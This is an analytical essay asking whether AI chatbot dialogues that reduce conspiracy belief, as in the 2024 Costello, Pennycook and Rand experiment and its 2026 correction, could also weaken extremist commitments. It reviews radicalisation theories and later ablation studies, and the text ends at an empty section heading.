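# Whether AI dialogues that reduce conspiracy belief also weaken extremist commitments

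## What an extremist commitment contains besides factual claims

A conspiracy theory attributes an event or condition to a secret plot by powerful people, despite a better-supported explanation. Belief in conspiracy theories is common, and most believers never join anything because of it. But some extremist movements base their worldview on a supposed plot. Nazi propaganda blamed a Jewish conspiracy for Germany's defeat in 1918, and parts of the violent far right today claim there is a plan to replace white populations with immigrants.

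*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported that a short conversation with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth. The paper has carried a correction since 2026. In these debunking dialogues, the model had instructions to argue each person out of a stated belief by answering that person's own reasons. If a chatbot can lower someone's confidence that a plot exists, perhaps it can also weaken their attachment to a movement formed around the plot.

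There are reasons to doubt that AI dialogues that reduce conspiracy belief also weaken extremist commitments. Costello and colleagues challenged the well-established view in psychology that people hold conspiracy theories because the theories satisfy needs for control, certainty or uniqueness and protect their standing in a group. If this fully explained conspiracy belief, facts should hardly matter, but in the experiment they seemed to. The outcome measured, however, was belief in a plot. A committed extremist usually has more needs and memberships at stake than a person who doubts the official account of an assassination, and much of what the extremist holds is not a factual claim.

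### Belief, attitude, intention and conduct

Researchers and governments disagree about what extremism is. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) compares three definitions to find a working one for identifying extremist text in language models' training data. The British government defines extremism as promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights, replace liberal democracy, or create a climate in which others can do so. J. M. Berger, an extremism researcher, defines it as the belief that one's own group's success or survival can never be separated from hostile action against another group. Alex Schmid, a terrorism scholar, lists traits such as hostility to pluralism, refusal to compromise and willingness to let the end justify the means.

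None of the three requires a conspiracy belief. Someone who wants minorities expelled by force could satisfy all three while knowing that nobody is secretly organising immigration. Believing that NASA staged the moon landings doesn't satisfy any of them. Conspiracy beliefs and extremism are still connected in practice. When Mattheis read sample texts by hand, she took the repetition of extremist conspiracy theories as one of the signs that a text should be coded as extremist.

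An extremist commitment is attachment to a movement or ideology that denies other groups basic rights or accepts violence against them. It combines factual claims, values, identity, grievance and sometimes readiness to act. Extremist sympathy is the weaker form, in which a person approves of the movement or ideology but has not joined it or acted for it. Online surveys are most likely to find this form.

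A commitment can be measured through belief, attitude, intention or conduct. A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that a plot exists. An attitude is an evaluation, such as how far violence for political ends is justified. Intention is what people say they would do, and conduct is what they do. These are only loosely linked. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) cite an old review by the psychologist Allan Wicker, who concluded from the studies of his day that attitudes were more often weakly related or unrelated to behaviour than closely related to it. As a comparison, they note that about 45 per cent of college students report having had suicidal thoughts, while about 5 per cent ever attempt suicide. A study that ends with a rating of belief has therefore measured only one of the four, and the others need separate measures.

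### Radical opinion and radical action

McCauley and Moskalenko, two psychologists of terrorism, built this looseness into a model with separate pyramids for opinion and action. At the base of the opinion pyramid are people who do not care about a cause. Above them are sympathisers, who believe in the cause but do not justify violence for it (a milder sense than "extremist sympathy" as defined above), then people who do justify violence, and at the top those who feel a personal moral duty to take it up. The action pyramid has the inactive at its base, then activists who stay within the law, then radicals who break it, then terrorists, whose illegal acts target civilians. A high place in one pyramid does not imply a high place in the other. People can also skip levels, unlike in earlier models, which described radicalisation as a staircase that each person climbs floor by floor.

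The main support for separating radical ideas from radical action is that far more people hold such ideas than act on them. In the polls that McCauley and Moskalenko use, at least 5 per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. They project this to about 50,000 adults in each country. Jihadist actors in either country number perhaps in the hundreds, so they conclude that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act. Some people also join in violence for reasons other than ideology, such as love for a friend, status, revenge or escape from their problems, and a number of jihadists adopted the ideology only after family or friends had brought them into a group.

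This is discouraging for debunking for two reasons. Most people a dialogue could reach would never have hurt anyone, and someone who joined an extremist group before coming to believe its claims may not need those beliefs to stay.

But the ninety-nine per cent figure is limited evidence. It is a rough division of poll answers by known cases, and it covers only jihadism, since McCauley and Moskalenko leave right-wing terrorism aside. More importantly, a low rate of action among believers does not show that belief has no effect on action. Smoking causes most lung cancer even though most smokers never develop it. The relevant measure is how much more often people with radical opinions act than otherwise similar people without them, and the poll figures do not give that. McCauley and Moskalenko themselves describe a rare type of lone attacker whose opinions and sympathy for victims do seem to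 lead to violence, such as Clayton Waagner, who shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats.

Despite these doubts, the separation still holds as a rule about measurement. On questionnaires, willingness to take legal action for a cause and willingness to take illegal or violent action are distinct dimensions, so a fall in one does not guarantee a fall in the other. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) still cites this finding in support of the model.

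### What holds a commitment in place

The pyramids sort people by what they think and do, but they do little to explain why a person stays attached when someone challenges their beliefs. Three other theories address that question, and they overlap and partly compete.

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski believes that everyone needs to matter and to have the respect of people whose opinion counts. He calls the pursuit of this the quest for significance. According to *Significance-Quest Theory* (Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues, 2022), people look for a way to satisfy the need only once it is activated by a loss (humiliation, rejection, failure) or the prospect of a gain, such as a chance of heroism. A narrative identifies which acts earn worth by linking them to a value that the community cherishes, and a network of other people vouches for the narrative and honours those who live up to it.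 An extremist movement's narrative identifies an enemy and presents fighting that enemy as the honourable thing to do.

Most of the factual claims are in the narrative, so a debunking dialogue works on one of three supports and leaves the need for significance and the network in place. The network can also help restore the narrative. Kruglanski and colleagues note that groups reject members who stray and unite when outsiders challenge the shared story. The theory also allows for a better outcome. Someone who fails to gain significance by one means may try another, so a person who stops believing in the enemy might look for respect elsewhere, although that could be in a rival movement with a different enemy.

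Some of the evidence linking a loss of significance to extremism is correlational. Detained members of a Sri Lankan armed group who felt less significant endorsed violent struggle more. Among people who had committed ideological crimes in the United States, those who had failed at work or suffered rejection or abuse were more likely to have turned to violence. Experiments give stronger evidence of cause but study milder commitments. In one, American students who recalled a humiliation then endorsed their existing party politics more strongly. A systematic review of 84 studies, *The significance quest theory and the 3N model*, found that researchers measure and manipulate need, narrative and network in widely differing ways. McCauley and Moskalenko object that a motive this general is hard to distinguish from the older idea that people turn aggressive when their status is lower than they think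 it should be. The division into three components is also unsettled, since a later version of the model, *Socioideology*, merges narrative and network. If that merger is right, a belief may not be separable from the group in which a person holds it.

William Swann and Ángel Gómez developed identity fusion theory after the attacks of 2001 in New York and 2004 in Madrid. Fusion is a feeling of oneness with a group, in which the border between the personal self and the group becomes porous and each seems to strengthen the other. Researchers measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I am one with the group" and "I make my group strong". In a typical experiment, researchers unsettled participants' view of themselves by giving them unexpectedly favourable feedback about their personal qualities. This increased endorsement of fighting and dying for the group among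 strongly fused participants, but not among weakly fused ones. Swann, Klein and Gómez (2024), in *Comprehensive Identity fusion theory (CIFT)*, take this as a sign that strongly fused people treat a challenge to themselves as a reason to defend the group.

Kruglanski treats membership as a means of gaining worth, but *Identity Fusion, Extreme Pro-Group Behavior, and the Path to Defusion* (Fredman, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2015) argues that for strongly fused people membership is the goal. If so, another source of respect will not easily replace it. Fusion is resilient but can end. Swann and colleagues warn that lowering a person's view of the group can loosen the tie, but is risky when the criticism comes from outside. A debunking dialogue does come from outside, though it criticises a claim, which people need not hear as an attack on the group. How a fused person hears it probably depends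 on how closely the claim has become part of what the group stands for. The revised theory makes this more pressing because it extends fusion from groups to ideologies and values, which cannot betray their followers as a leader can.

The third account concerns sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits. The anthropologist Scott Atran, the psychologist Jeremy Ginges and their colleagues have studied conflicts involving such values. According to Swann and colleagues, the idea draws on work by Philip Tetlock, who held that a sacred value carries an absolute prohibition, so that even a hypothetical violation provokes outrage. Atran combined this idea with fusion and used the term "devoted actors" for people who hold a sacred value and are fused with a group. Several studies have found such people unusually willing to make large sacrifices. Arguments about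 gains and losses do not address a value held in this way. An argument about whether a plot exists may not address it either, if the person would hold the value with or without a plot.

Swann and colleagues have two objections to how sacred values have been studied. First, researchers have mostly identified these values by their consequences, such as refusal to bargain, which does not explain what makes a value sacred. Second, in six studies of American and Spanish participants with strong views on guns or abortion, a measure of fusion with the value predicted willingness to fight and die for the cause better than the usual measure of sacredness did. The fusion questionnaire is their own, and the outcome was again what people said they were willing to do. The two camps disagree about which measure is better, but both agree that a person can be attached to a value in a way that ordinary persuasion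 does not affect.

### The "Great Replacement" in six parts

The "Great Replacement" theory, which the French writer Renaud Camus named in a 2011 book, shows how these things combine. In its usual form, the theory is that elites are deliberately replacing the white population of Europe or North America with non-white immigrants. In many versions the elites are Jewish. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 titled his manifesto "The Great Replacement". An adherent's commitment has at least six separable parts.

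| Component | What an adherent might say | What evidence can do |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic claims | "White people will soon be a minority here." | Correct the figures, some of which are roughly right |
| Deliberate plot | "The elites planned this." | Contradict it directly |
| Value placed on an ethnic majority | "This country ought to stay white." | Nothing directly; it can remove factual reasons for the value |
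| Personal grievance | "People like me have lost everything." | Dispute the cause, less often the loss |
| Belonging to a community | "These are the only people who understand me." | Little, unless it concerns how the group treats its members |
| Licence for violence | "We have a right to defend ourselves." | Remove the supposed attack; the moral rule remains |

The demographic claims are awkward to debunk because they mix truth with exaggeration. Immigrants and their children make up a growing share of the population in many Western countries, and official projections for the United States put non-Hispanic white people below half of the population around the middle of this century. An honest chatbot has to concede both points. It can then dispute the claimed speed of the change, the categories used (such as whether the child of one white and one Hispanic parent counts as "replaced"), and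 above all the inference that the change was planned.

Evidence is most effective against the claim of a plot. Immigration policy has a long public record of lost votes, lobbying by employers, court rulings and governments that promised cuts but did not deliver them, and low birth rates among natives occur without anyone organising them. The claim of a plot is also the only one of the six that is strictly a conspiracy belief, so a debunking dialogue like those of 2024 would address that claim.

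No fact about migration contradicts the wish for an ethnic majority, but the wish may still depend on factual beliefs. For example, a man may want a white majority because he thinks mixed societies are always violent, and someone could show him peaceful ones. If he then finds a new reason to want the same thing, his preference probably did not depend on the first reason.

Grievance similarly combines a real loss with a disputed explanation of it. Kruglanski and colleagues describe a survey of white people in New Zealand and the United States about two mass shootings by avowed white supremacists, including the one in Christchurch. Respondents who felt they had lost power in society endorsed ethnic nationalism more and were less certain that hatred or prejudice had motivated the gunmen. The survey suggests that a sense of lost standing affects how people interpret the facts of an attack as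 well as what they want from politics, although it cannot show whether the sense of loss came before these views.

Correcting belief in the plot might weaken the licence for violence more than any other part of the commitment, since adherents usually justify violence as self-defence. That argument assumes that somebody is attacking the group on purpose, that peaceful remedies have failed, and that violence against these particular victims would stop the attack. It also relies on the moral rule that people may defend themselves, which nearly everyone accepts. If there is no deliberate attack, the same act looks like murder even by the adherent's own rule. But the correction works only on someone whose justification requires the attack to be deliberate. An adherent who fits Berger's definition may see the other group's mere presence as threat enough, and then the demographic claims and the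 value placed on a majority can support violence without any plot.

### Three rival predictions

If hostility, support for violence and attachment to the movement depend on the factual claims about a plot, successfully debunking those claims should weaken all three. Belief in the plot would fall first, and the others would follow, falling most among the people whose belief fell most. They may not fall immediately, because people may need time to work out what else they no longer have reason to think.

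The claims may instead be justifications that people adopt after they have become attached. Then belief in the plot may weaken while the attachment remains, and the person may drift back to the old claim or adopt another that justifies the same attachment. *The Power of Trump's Big Lie*, by Moniz and Swann, offers some evidence for this order from repeated surveys of Donald Trump's supporters. The more fused with Trump respondents were before the 2020 election, the more strongly they later believed his false claim that fraud had cost him victory. This evidence is limited because support for a politician is not in itself an extremist commitment, the study measured fusion but did not assign it, and the sample shrank from 402 in the first wave to 130 in the third, according to the *Appendix for "The Power of Trump's Big Lie"*. Moniz and Swann also report that the lie, once accepted, became a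 foundation for further beliefs and attitudes that protected the same identity. Removing a claim that began as a justification might therefore do some good, even though the claim was not the original cause.

The remaining possibility is that the claims matter only for some people and at some stages. McCauley and Moskalenko summarise the sociologist Quintan Wiktorowicz's study of the British Islamist group al-Muhajiroun, which suggests how this could happen. Recruits began with a personal crisis or grievance that opened them to new ideas, met activists through friends, study circles and debates, and only then came to accept the group's leader as the one legitimate interpreter of Islam. A good counterargument might have made a difference in the study circle. Once recruits relied on the leader to settle questions of fact, the same argument would also have had to overcome their trust in him.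 Similarly, in the original analysis by Costello and colleagues, the dialogues had a smaller effect on participants who rated the conspiracy theory as more important to their worldview.

A study can distinguish between these predictions only if it assigns the dialogue at random and measures both belief and attachment in the same people before and after. Even if both fell, this would not prove that one caused the other, because a patient and courteous conversation might lower hostility by itself. An unchanged attachment would also be weak evidence if the participants had little attachment to begin with. The conditional prediction is the hardest to refute, since almost any mixed result will fit it after the fact. To test it, researchers have to specify beforehand which people should change, such as those low in fusion or new to a movement, and then check whether only those people do.

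## The 2024 experiment with conspiracy believers and its 2026 correction

Costello and colleagues assigned their dialogues at random and measured belief before and after each conversation, so they could test whether talking to the model lowered belief. They ran the experiment in January 2024 (Study 1) and again, with changes, in February and March (Study 2). The participants were American adults paid to take online surveys. Two years later the researchers learned of errors in how they had screened participants and assembled the data. After the correction, the overall reduction in belief was still about a fifth. The detailed figures below come from the 2024 manuscript, so the corrected values may differ a little.

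### The procedure

Participants began by describing, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible and explaining what evidence or experiences had led them to it. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed the answer into one sentence, following instructions to state the claim as the participant would and not to hint that it was a conspiracy theory. The participant then rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The main result is how far this rating of the focal belief changed.

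Because each person supplied their own claim, the same rating can refer to very different beliefs. Of two people who both answered 80, one might have been rating the claim that there was a second gunman in Dallas and the other the claim that a cure for cancer is being hidden. But this design also let the model respond to each person's own reasons, which a text written for everyone cannot do.

A random 60 per cent of participants then had a debunking dialogue. The model received each person's theory, reasons and rating, with instructions to use simple language and "very effectively persuade" the person to stop believing the theory. The reasons they had already written served as their opening message. Three rounds followed, lasting 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies often ran to hundreds of words. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards they rated the same sentence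 again.

The other 40 per cent, the controls, talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. They were needed because the researchers analysed only people who had rated their theory at 50 or above. Some of these people will have given an unusually high first rating by chance, and their second rating would tend to be lower even without persuasion. The change in the controls' ratings shows how large that drift is. But people in the dialogue group, unlike the controls, had just read three long rebuttals of their theory and could guess which answer the researchers hoped for. Comparing the two groups cannot rule out that some people gave that answer for this reason.

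### How far belief fell

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fall in the dialogue group, in points out of 100 | 16.8 | 12.3 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 13.8 to 19.7 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
| Fall as a share of starting belief, dialogue group | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall as a share of starting belief, controls | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Follow-up | 10 days and 2 months | None |

Study 1 began by asking participants to rate 15 well-known conspiracy theories, which may have prompted some to name a theory they would not otherwise have thought of. For Study 2, the researchers dropped the list and asked more gently whether participants found any such theories compelling. They also disabled pasting so that participants could not easily have a chatbot write their answers. The effect was smaller in points than in Study 1 but almost the same as a percentage of starting belief. Belief also fell by 11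 points among another 101 people, from a survey panel known for inattentive respondents, but there was no control group for comparison.

The evidence that the effect lasts comes from Study 1 alone. Average belief in the focal theory did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and either follow-up. Of the original participants, 631 answered after ten days and 529 after two months, by which time about 32 per cent had dropped out, at nearly equal rates in the two groups. As a check, the researchers assumed that everyone missing had returned to their original belief and still found a difference of 12.7 points. But they counted only 14 per cent as missing, which fits the ten-day follow-up better than the two-month one, so the check probably does not cover everyone who had dropped out by two months.

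The effects were 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.16 for earlier interventions in a meta-analysis that Costello and colleagues cite. This comparison somewhat overstates the dialogues' advantage. Much of the earlier work tried to prevent belief, or tested arguments on people who may never have held the theory. The researchers also divided by the spread of starting beliefs in a sample that excluded everyone below 50, and a narrower spread makes the same fall look larger. Even so, a fall of 12 to 17 points is large for an eight-minute conversation.

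In Study 1, the dialogues also reduced belief in theories they had not addressed. Across the rest of the list of 15, average belief fell by 3.05 points in the dialogue group and rose by 1.64 among controls. For theories that a person had believed beforehand, it fell by 9.39 points in the dialogue group and 3.32 among controls, and the groups still differed by 5.34 points at two months. People may have learned to weigh evidence better, or they may have become less willing to believe in any conspiracy, including real ones. To test this, the researchers had added three true conspiracies to the list, including the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. The dialogues widened the gap between belief in true and false conspiracies by 1.46 points, but this fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), so either explanation remains possible.

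Costello and colleagues also hired a professional fact-checker to check the model's claims. In sample conversations from the 11 main topics, the checker rated 127 of 128 claims true and one misleading, and found no political bias. This is reassuring, although it is one person's judgement of a small sample. About 1.2 per cent of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened. The model had instructions to argue against these beliefs too, but these participants' belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points, though the margin of error is too wide for the figure to mean much.

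### What the average means for one person

People in the Study 1 dialogue group started with an average belief rating of about 84. A fall of 21 per cent brought the average to about 66, between "uncertain" and "probably true", so most of them still believed the theory, but with less confidence.

After the dialogue, 27.4 per cent of participants in Study 1 were below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 per cent of controls. The conversation therefore moved about one person in four from leaning towards the theory to leaning against it. This overstates the change in some cases, since it includes anyone who went only from 55 to 45.

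Individual responses also varied widely around the averages. Costello and colleagues opened a public website, DebunkBot, where anyone could have a similar conversation. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) found that 61 per cent of visitors became less certain of their theory, 23 per cent did not change and 17 per cent became more certain. The most common pattern, seen in 9 per cent of visitors, was a rating of 100 both before and after the conversation. The site had no control group, so it is impossible to tell how many of the increases were reactions to the argument and how many were due to carelessness or trolling.

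The visitors were also an unusual group. Sixty-eight per cent of those who stated a party leaning were Democrats of some kind, and more had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. About a third of participants refused to let researchers use their data. Dollman regrets this most, because researchers would most like to study people wary enough to refuse.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversing with a chatbot helps to reduce beliefs in conspiracy theories* (2024), Daniel Toribio-Florez, a psychologist at the University of Kent, illustrated a modest fall in belief with a person whose confidence in a conspiracy theory drops from 95 to 85 per cent. The dialogue has introduced some doubt, but this person still believes the theory. He thought that people should expect less of the method with radicalised groups, and that in some cases the effect would be too small.

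### People for whom the belief mattered most

His caution draws on differences that Costello and colleagues found among their participants. Before the conversation in Study 2, they asked participants how important the theory was "to your personal beliefs or understanding of the world", on a scale from 0 to 8. The dialogue had a smaller effect on people who rated the theory as more important. Among those who chose the highest rating, it lowered belief by 5.8 points more than the control conversation did, compared with about 12 points for Study 2 as a whole.

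The first of these numbers has a wide confidence interval, from 0.3 to 11.4 points, so the true effect on people who gave the highest rating could be almost nothing or nearly the average. The researchers also ran an analysis they had not originally planned, using a machine-learning method that estimates the effect for people with different combinations of traits. The median estimate for those who called their theory extremely important was 9.7 points. Together, the two analyses suggest that these people moved roughly half to four-fifths as far as the average participant.

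Costello and colleagues emphasise that the effect did not disappear. They had looked for a sharp drop among the most committed believers, as one would expect if such people were closed to evidence. Adding importance ratings to the statistical model improved it only slightly. These results count against the strong view that attachment to a belief makes argument useless. They give weaker support to the abstract's claim that the dialogues worked on "deeply entrenched beliefs", because the average importance rating was between 3.4 and 3.8, just below the middle of the scale.

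The effect was also larger among people who trusted AI and public institutions more. For people with minimal trust in AI, the median estimate was 9.8 points. The result for institutions is harder to interpret because the researchers asked about institutional trust after the conversation, and being persuaded may itself have increased people's trust. In the small additional sample, trust in AI did rise after the dialogue. If distrust weakens the effect, that is a problem for work with extremists, many of whom regard official sources as part of the plot.

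Even a precise result for the highest importance rating would be a weak guide to how members of a movement would respond, because the rating measures how much a theory matters to a person's understanding of the world, not their ties to other believers. Someone could answer 8 after reading forty books on the Kennedy assassination without ever having met another believer. A man who joined a far-right group because his friends were in it could rate the group's favourite theory 3 and still be unwilling to consider leaving.

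Most of the theories in the experiment also had little connection with extremist movements. The Kennedy assassination and hidden aliens made up more than a quarter of those that participants named. Fraud in the 2020 American election accounted for 4 to 5 per cent. The dialogues lowered belief in that theory by 10.6 points, so they affected at least one politically charged claim. Theories about the Illuminati or a New World Order, which sometimes overlap with antisemitic ones, made up about 3 per cent in Study 1 and 6 per cent in Study 2.

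Membership could weaken the effect further, because a member who starts to doubt has friends who will answer the chatbot's arguments the next day. I don't assume that membership always weakens the effect.

The reverse is also possible, because a group that commits its members to definite claims gives a critic something specific to refute. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the dialogues would work on people active in conspiracy groups.

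### Intentions and the missing measure of conduct

In Study 2, the researchers also asked participants what they intended to do. After a debunking dialogue, participants were more willing than controls to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and more willing to ignore or argue with people who believed it. If they acted on this, they would hear the theory less often from others, which could weaken the influence of a network that sustains a shared narrative. But the question about believers combines avoiding them with confronting them, and neither question measures whether anyone lost interest in a group they belonged to.

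The question closest to measuring participation in a movement asked people how likely they would be to join if others they knew were going to protest or take action in support of the theory. Intentions fell slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Few people had wanted to protest in the first place, so the researchers suspected a floor effect, meaning that most answers were already too low to fall much further. Only answers from the second half of Study 2 are usable, because the question did not originally say whether the protest would support or oppose the theory.

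The researchers also tried to measure behavior. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asked the participant to sign it. Many of the petitions did not oppose the theory. For example, one participant who thought the government was hiding aliens received a petition for greater government transparency about aliens. Crowd workers checked 404 of the petitions and judged that only about half opposed the participant's theory, and the researchers discarded the measure. The experiment therefore provides no usable evidence about what people did after the conversation.

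### The expression of concern and the correction

In May 2026, Costello and colleagues told *Science*, which had published their paper, about problems with their data. In June the journal issued an editorial expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper while an investigation continues. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reports that the screening rules in the manuscript did not match those in the published analysis code, and that an error in merging files had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. These problems made some of the reported values hard to reproduce.

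The accepted manuscript is also inconsistent about its sample size. It lists 774 people in Study 1 and 668 and 885 in the two halves of Study 2, a total of 2,327, but the abstract gives 2,190.

The researchers sent *Science* a new analysis that started from the raw data. They reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that no finding or conclusion would change. *Science* was still evaluating the new analysis, so readers had only the researchers' own account of it.

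On 29 September 2026 the researchers replaced the files in their public data archive. The new version of *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) has screened samples of 748 people in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2. The primary analyses include the 2,044 who rated their belief both before and after the conversation, about 7 per cent fewer than the 2,190 in the original abstract. The revised abstract keeps the findings of a reduction in belief of about 20 per cent, its persistence for two months, and effects on other beliefs and intentions. The researchers also deposited the code and inputs that others need to reconstruct the analysis.

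The faults were serious for a paper that had won a major prize from the journal's publisher a few months earlier, but there is good reason to doubt that they created the main effect. The screening rules in the manuscript depend on what people wrote or answered before the conversation, so applying them inconsistently should affect the dialogue and control groups in much the same way and would be unlikely to produce a difference of 12 to 17 points between them. The faults are more likely to have affected the exact effect sizes for small groups, such as people who gave the highest importance rating, because adding or removing a few people could shift those results noticeably.

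Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The merging error in the original files could not have affected these experiments because they collected data from new participants. Nyhan's statement did not include sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

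### Whether the needs behind the belief remain

Bonnefon and Bago (2024) welcomed the experiment in *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, a commentary that *Science* published alongside the original paper. They saw the experiment as evidence that AI, which many people blame for spreading misinformation, can also reduce it. They concluded that sufficiently compelling evidence can counter even deeply entrenched views.

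One objection to that optimism is that the psychological needs behind a belief may remain after the belief weakens. Someone who adopted a conspiracy theory because the world seemed frightening and chaotic may find the world just as frightening after eight minutes with a chatbot, and may then return to the theory or replace it with another.

The results give some evidence against both outcomes. Average belief had not climbed back after two months, and belief in other theories fell, though it should have risen if people were looking for a replacement. But two months is a short time, and people could easily have adopted a replacement that was not on the list of 15 theories. The researchers did not measure the needs themselves, so they cannot say whether participants felt safer, more certain or more valued than before.

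In Costello and colleagues' experiment, the model mostly offered evidence and alternative explanations and made little attempt to meet anyone's psychological needs, yet belief fell. They infer that needs are not the main thing sustaining such beliefs, but grant that needs may play some part in forming and maintaining them. In American University's *Insights and Impact*, Costello describes conspiracy theories as claims about the world that people think they have evidence for, but he also accepts that believing them can have psychological value. A later experiment, *Just the facts*, varied the dialogues to find out which features change minds.

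This narrows the disagreement but does not settle it. Toribio-Florez notes in his comments for Science Media Centre Spain that need-based theories predict that satisfying a need will help prevent or reduce the belief. The experiment did not test that prediction, because no group of participants had a conversation designed to satisfy a need. A belief can depend on both evidence and need, so weakening the evidence for it does not show that need played no part. This objection is stronger for extremist commitments, because a movement may provide respect and company that a theory about the moon landings does not.

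### Outcomes the researchers did not measure

None of the reported outcomes concerns attachment to a group. Participants did not say whether they belonged to a community of believers, how close they felt to it or whether they would miss it.

The researchers also did not measure participants' hostility towards the people many conspiracy theories accuse, such as politicians, scientists or an ethnic group. Study 2 included questions about trust in other people and in institutions, but a person can distrust a government without hating anyone. A later experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories did measure attitudes towards Jews.

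The researchers also did not ask whether political violence is justified. If they had, support for it would probably have started too low for them to detect a fall, because most people in general survey samples reject political violence and few of these participants were willing even to join a protest.

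## Whether facts, rapport or the machine itself changes minds

Knowing why belief fell in the 2024 experiment would help predict how far the effect could extend. If the evidence changed people's minds, the effect should be weakest for commitments that make few checkable claims. If people changed their minds because a patient listener took them seriously, the same patience might help even with those commitments. If they deferred to a machine because it seemed impartial, the effect would depend on trust in AI.

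In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried to separate these explanations by changing one feature of the dialogue at a time. A 2025 preprint of the paper described a single experiment with 1,297 participants in eight groups, each given a different version of the procedure. The 2026 version reports 1,290 participants in that experiment and adds a second one with 903.

### Removing one feature at a time

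All participants in the first experiment discussed their own conspiracy theory with GPT-4. One arm repeated the standard debunking dialogue of 2024, and each of the other seven changed one thing about it. In the last column of the table, a positive number means that belief fell further than in the standard dialogue. Brackets in that column show 95 per cent credible intervals, which have a 95 per cent probability of containing the true difference if the statistical model is right.

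| Arm | Fall in belief, in points out of 100 (95% confidence interval) | Difference from the standard dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) | |
| Model informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Model keeps its replies short | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Participants know the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
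| Participants expect a debate with the AI | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| Rated statement omits the participant's evidence | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| Participants rate the belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| Model uses no facts or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

Two of these arms checked how belief was measured. Participants rate a sentence that often includes their own reasons, so a lower rating might mean only that they rejected a piece of evidence while still believing in the plot. Belief fell just as far when the sentence left those reasons out. Writing out their evidence might also inflate participants' first rating or prompt doubts by itself, but asking for the rating earlier made no clear difference.

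Only the arm without facts clearly differed from the standard dialogue, reducing belief by about a third as much. Its instructions prohibited any appeal to reason, including counterevidence, critical thinking and alternative explanations, although the model still had to make clear that it considered the theory false. It used stories, analogies and feelings instead. In 91 per cent of its first messages, it asked people to think about others, such as the victims and first responders of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

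The 2025 preprint reported a null result for this arm. In the 2026 version the interval excludes zero, but the experiment had no untreated group. In the second experiment, people who talked about something unrelated lowered their ratings by 1.4 points, so part of the 3.8-point fall would probably have happened without the treatment.

The researchers also removed more than "facts" in this arm. The instructions ruled out logic as well as evidence, and the model almost stopped citing sources. Conversations in this arm contained an average of 0.7 specific empirical claims, compared with about 13 in the others. The result shows that the combination matters, but it can't show which part a person needs to hear. The short replies contained about a third fewer claims and worked at least as well, so adding claims does not always help.

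The other arms were too small to reliably detect a loss of less than about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. The data make it very likely that every version with evidence kept at least half of that effect, but a warm tone or an apparently neutral AI could still have contributed a few points.

### Conversations with less rapport

No arm was designed to remove rapport, but two reduced it as a side effect. The researchers had another language model rate the first message of each conversation for rapport and common ground. Compared with the standard dialogue, the messages that only informed scored 1.42 standard deviations lower, and the short messages scored 1.12 lower. Belief fell about as far in both arms as in the standard dialogue. The arm without facts scored almost the same on rapport as the standard dialogue but lost most of the effect on belief.

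This is better evidence than the correlations in the same paper, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, but the correlations agree with it. Each additional standard deviation of factual rebuttal was associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief (2.3 to 7.3), while more rapport made no visible difference (−0.1, from −2.2 to 1.9). The preprint identified reasoning-based tactics as the only significant link between the instructions and belief change. The 2026 analysis adds citing sources and experts, at 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.2).

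The second experiment tested whether the back-and-forth of conversation was necessary. It used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and compared the standard dialogue with a single tailored message and with a chat about an unrelated topic. The dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat did (9.7 to 16.5), and the single message by 10.3 points more (6.9 to 13.7). The message therefore had an estimated 79 per cent of the dialogue's effect, although the interval runs from 58 to 101 per cent. It still answered the person's own reasons, so only the back-and-forth was removed.

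Together, these results are strong evidence against the idea that people gave up their theories because a patient listener made them feel understood. They don't show that rapport is useless, because nobody tried to increase it. A few polite sentences from a chatbot create weaker rapport than months of contact with a mentor or an old friend, which these experiments did not include. That stronger rapport is the kind that would matter for someone whose movement provides most of their company.

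### People who thought they were talking to a human

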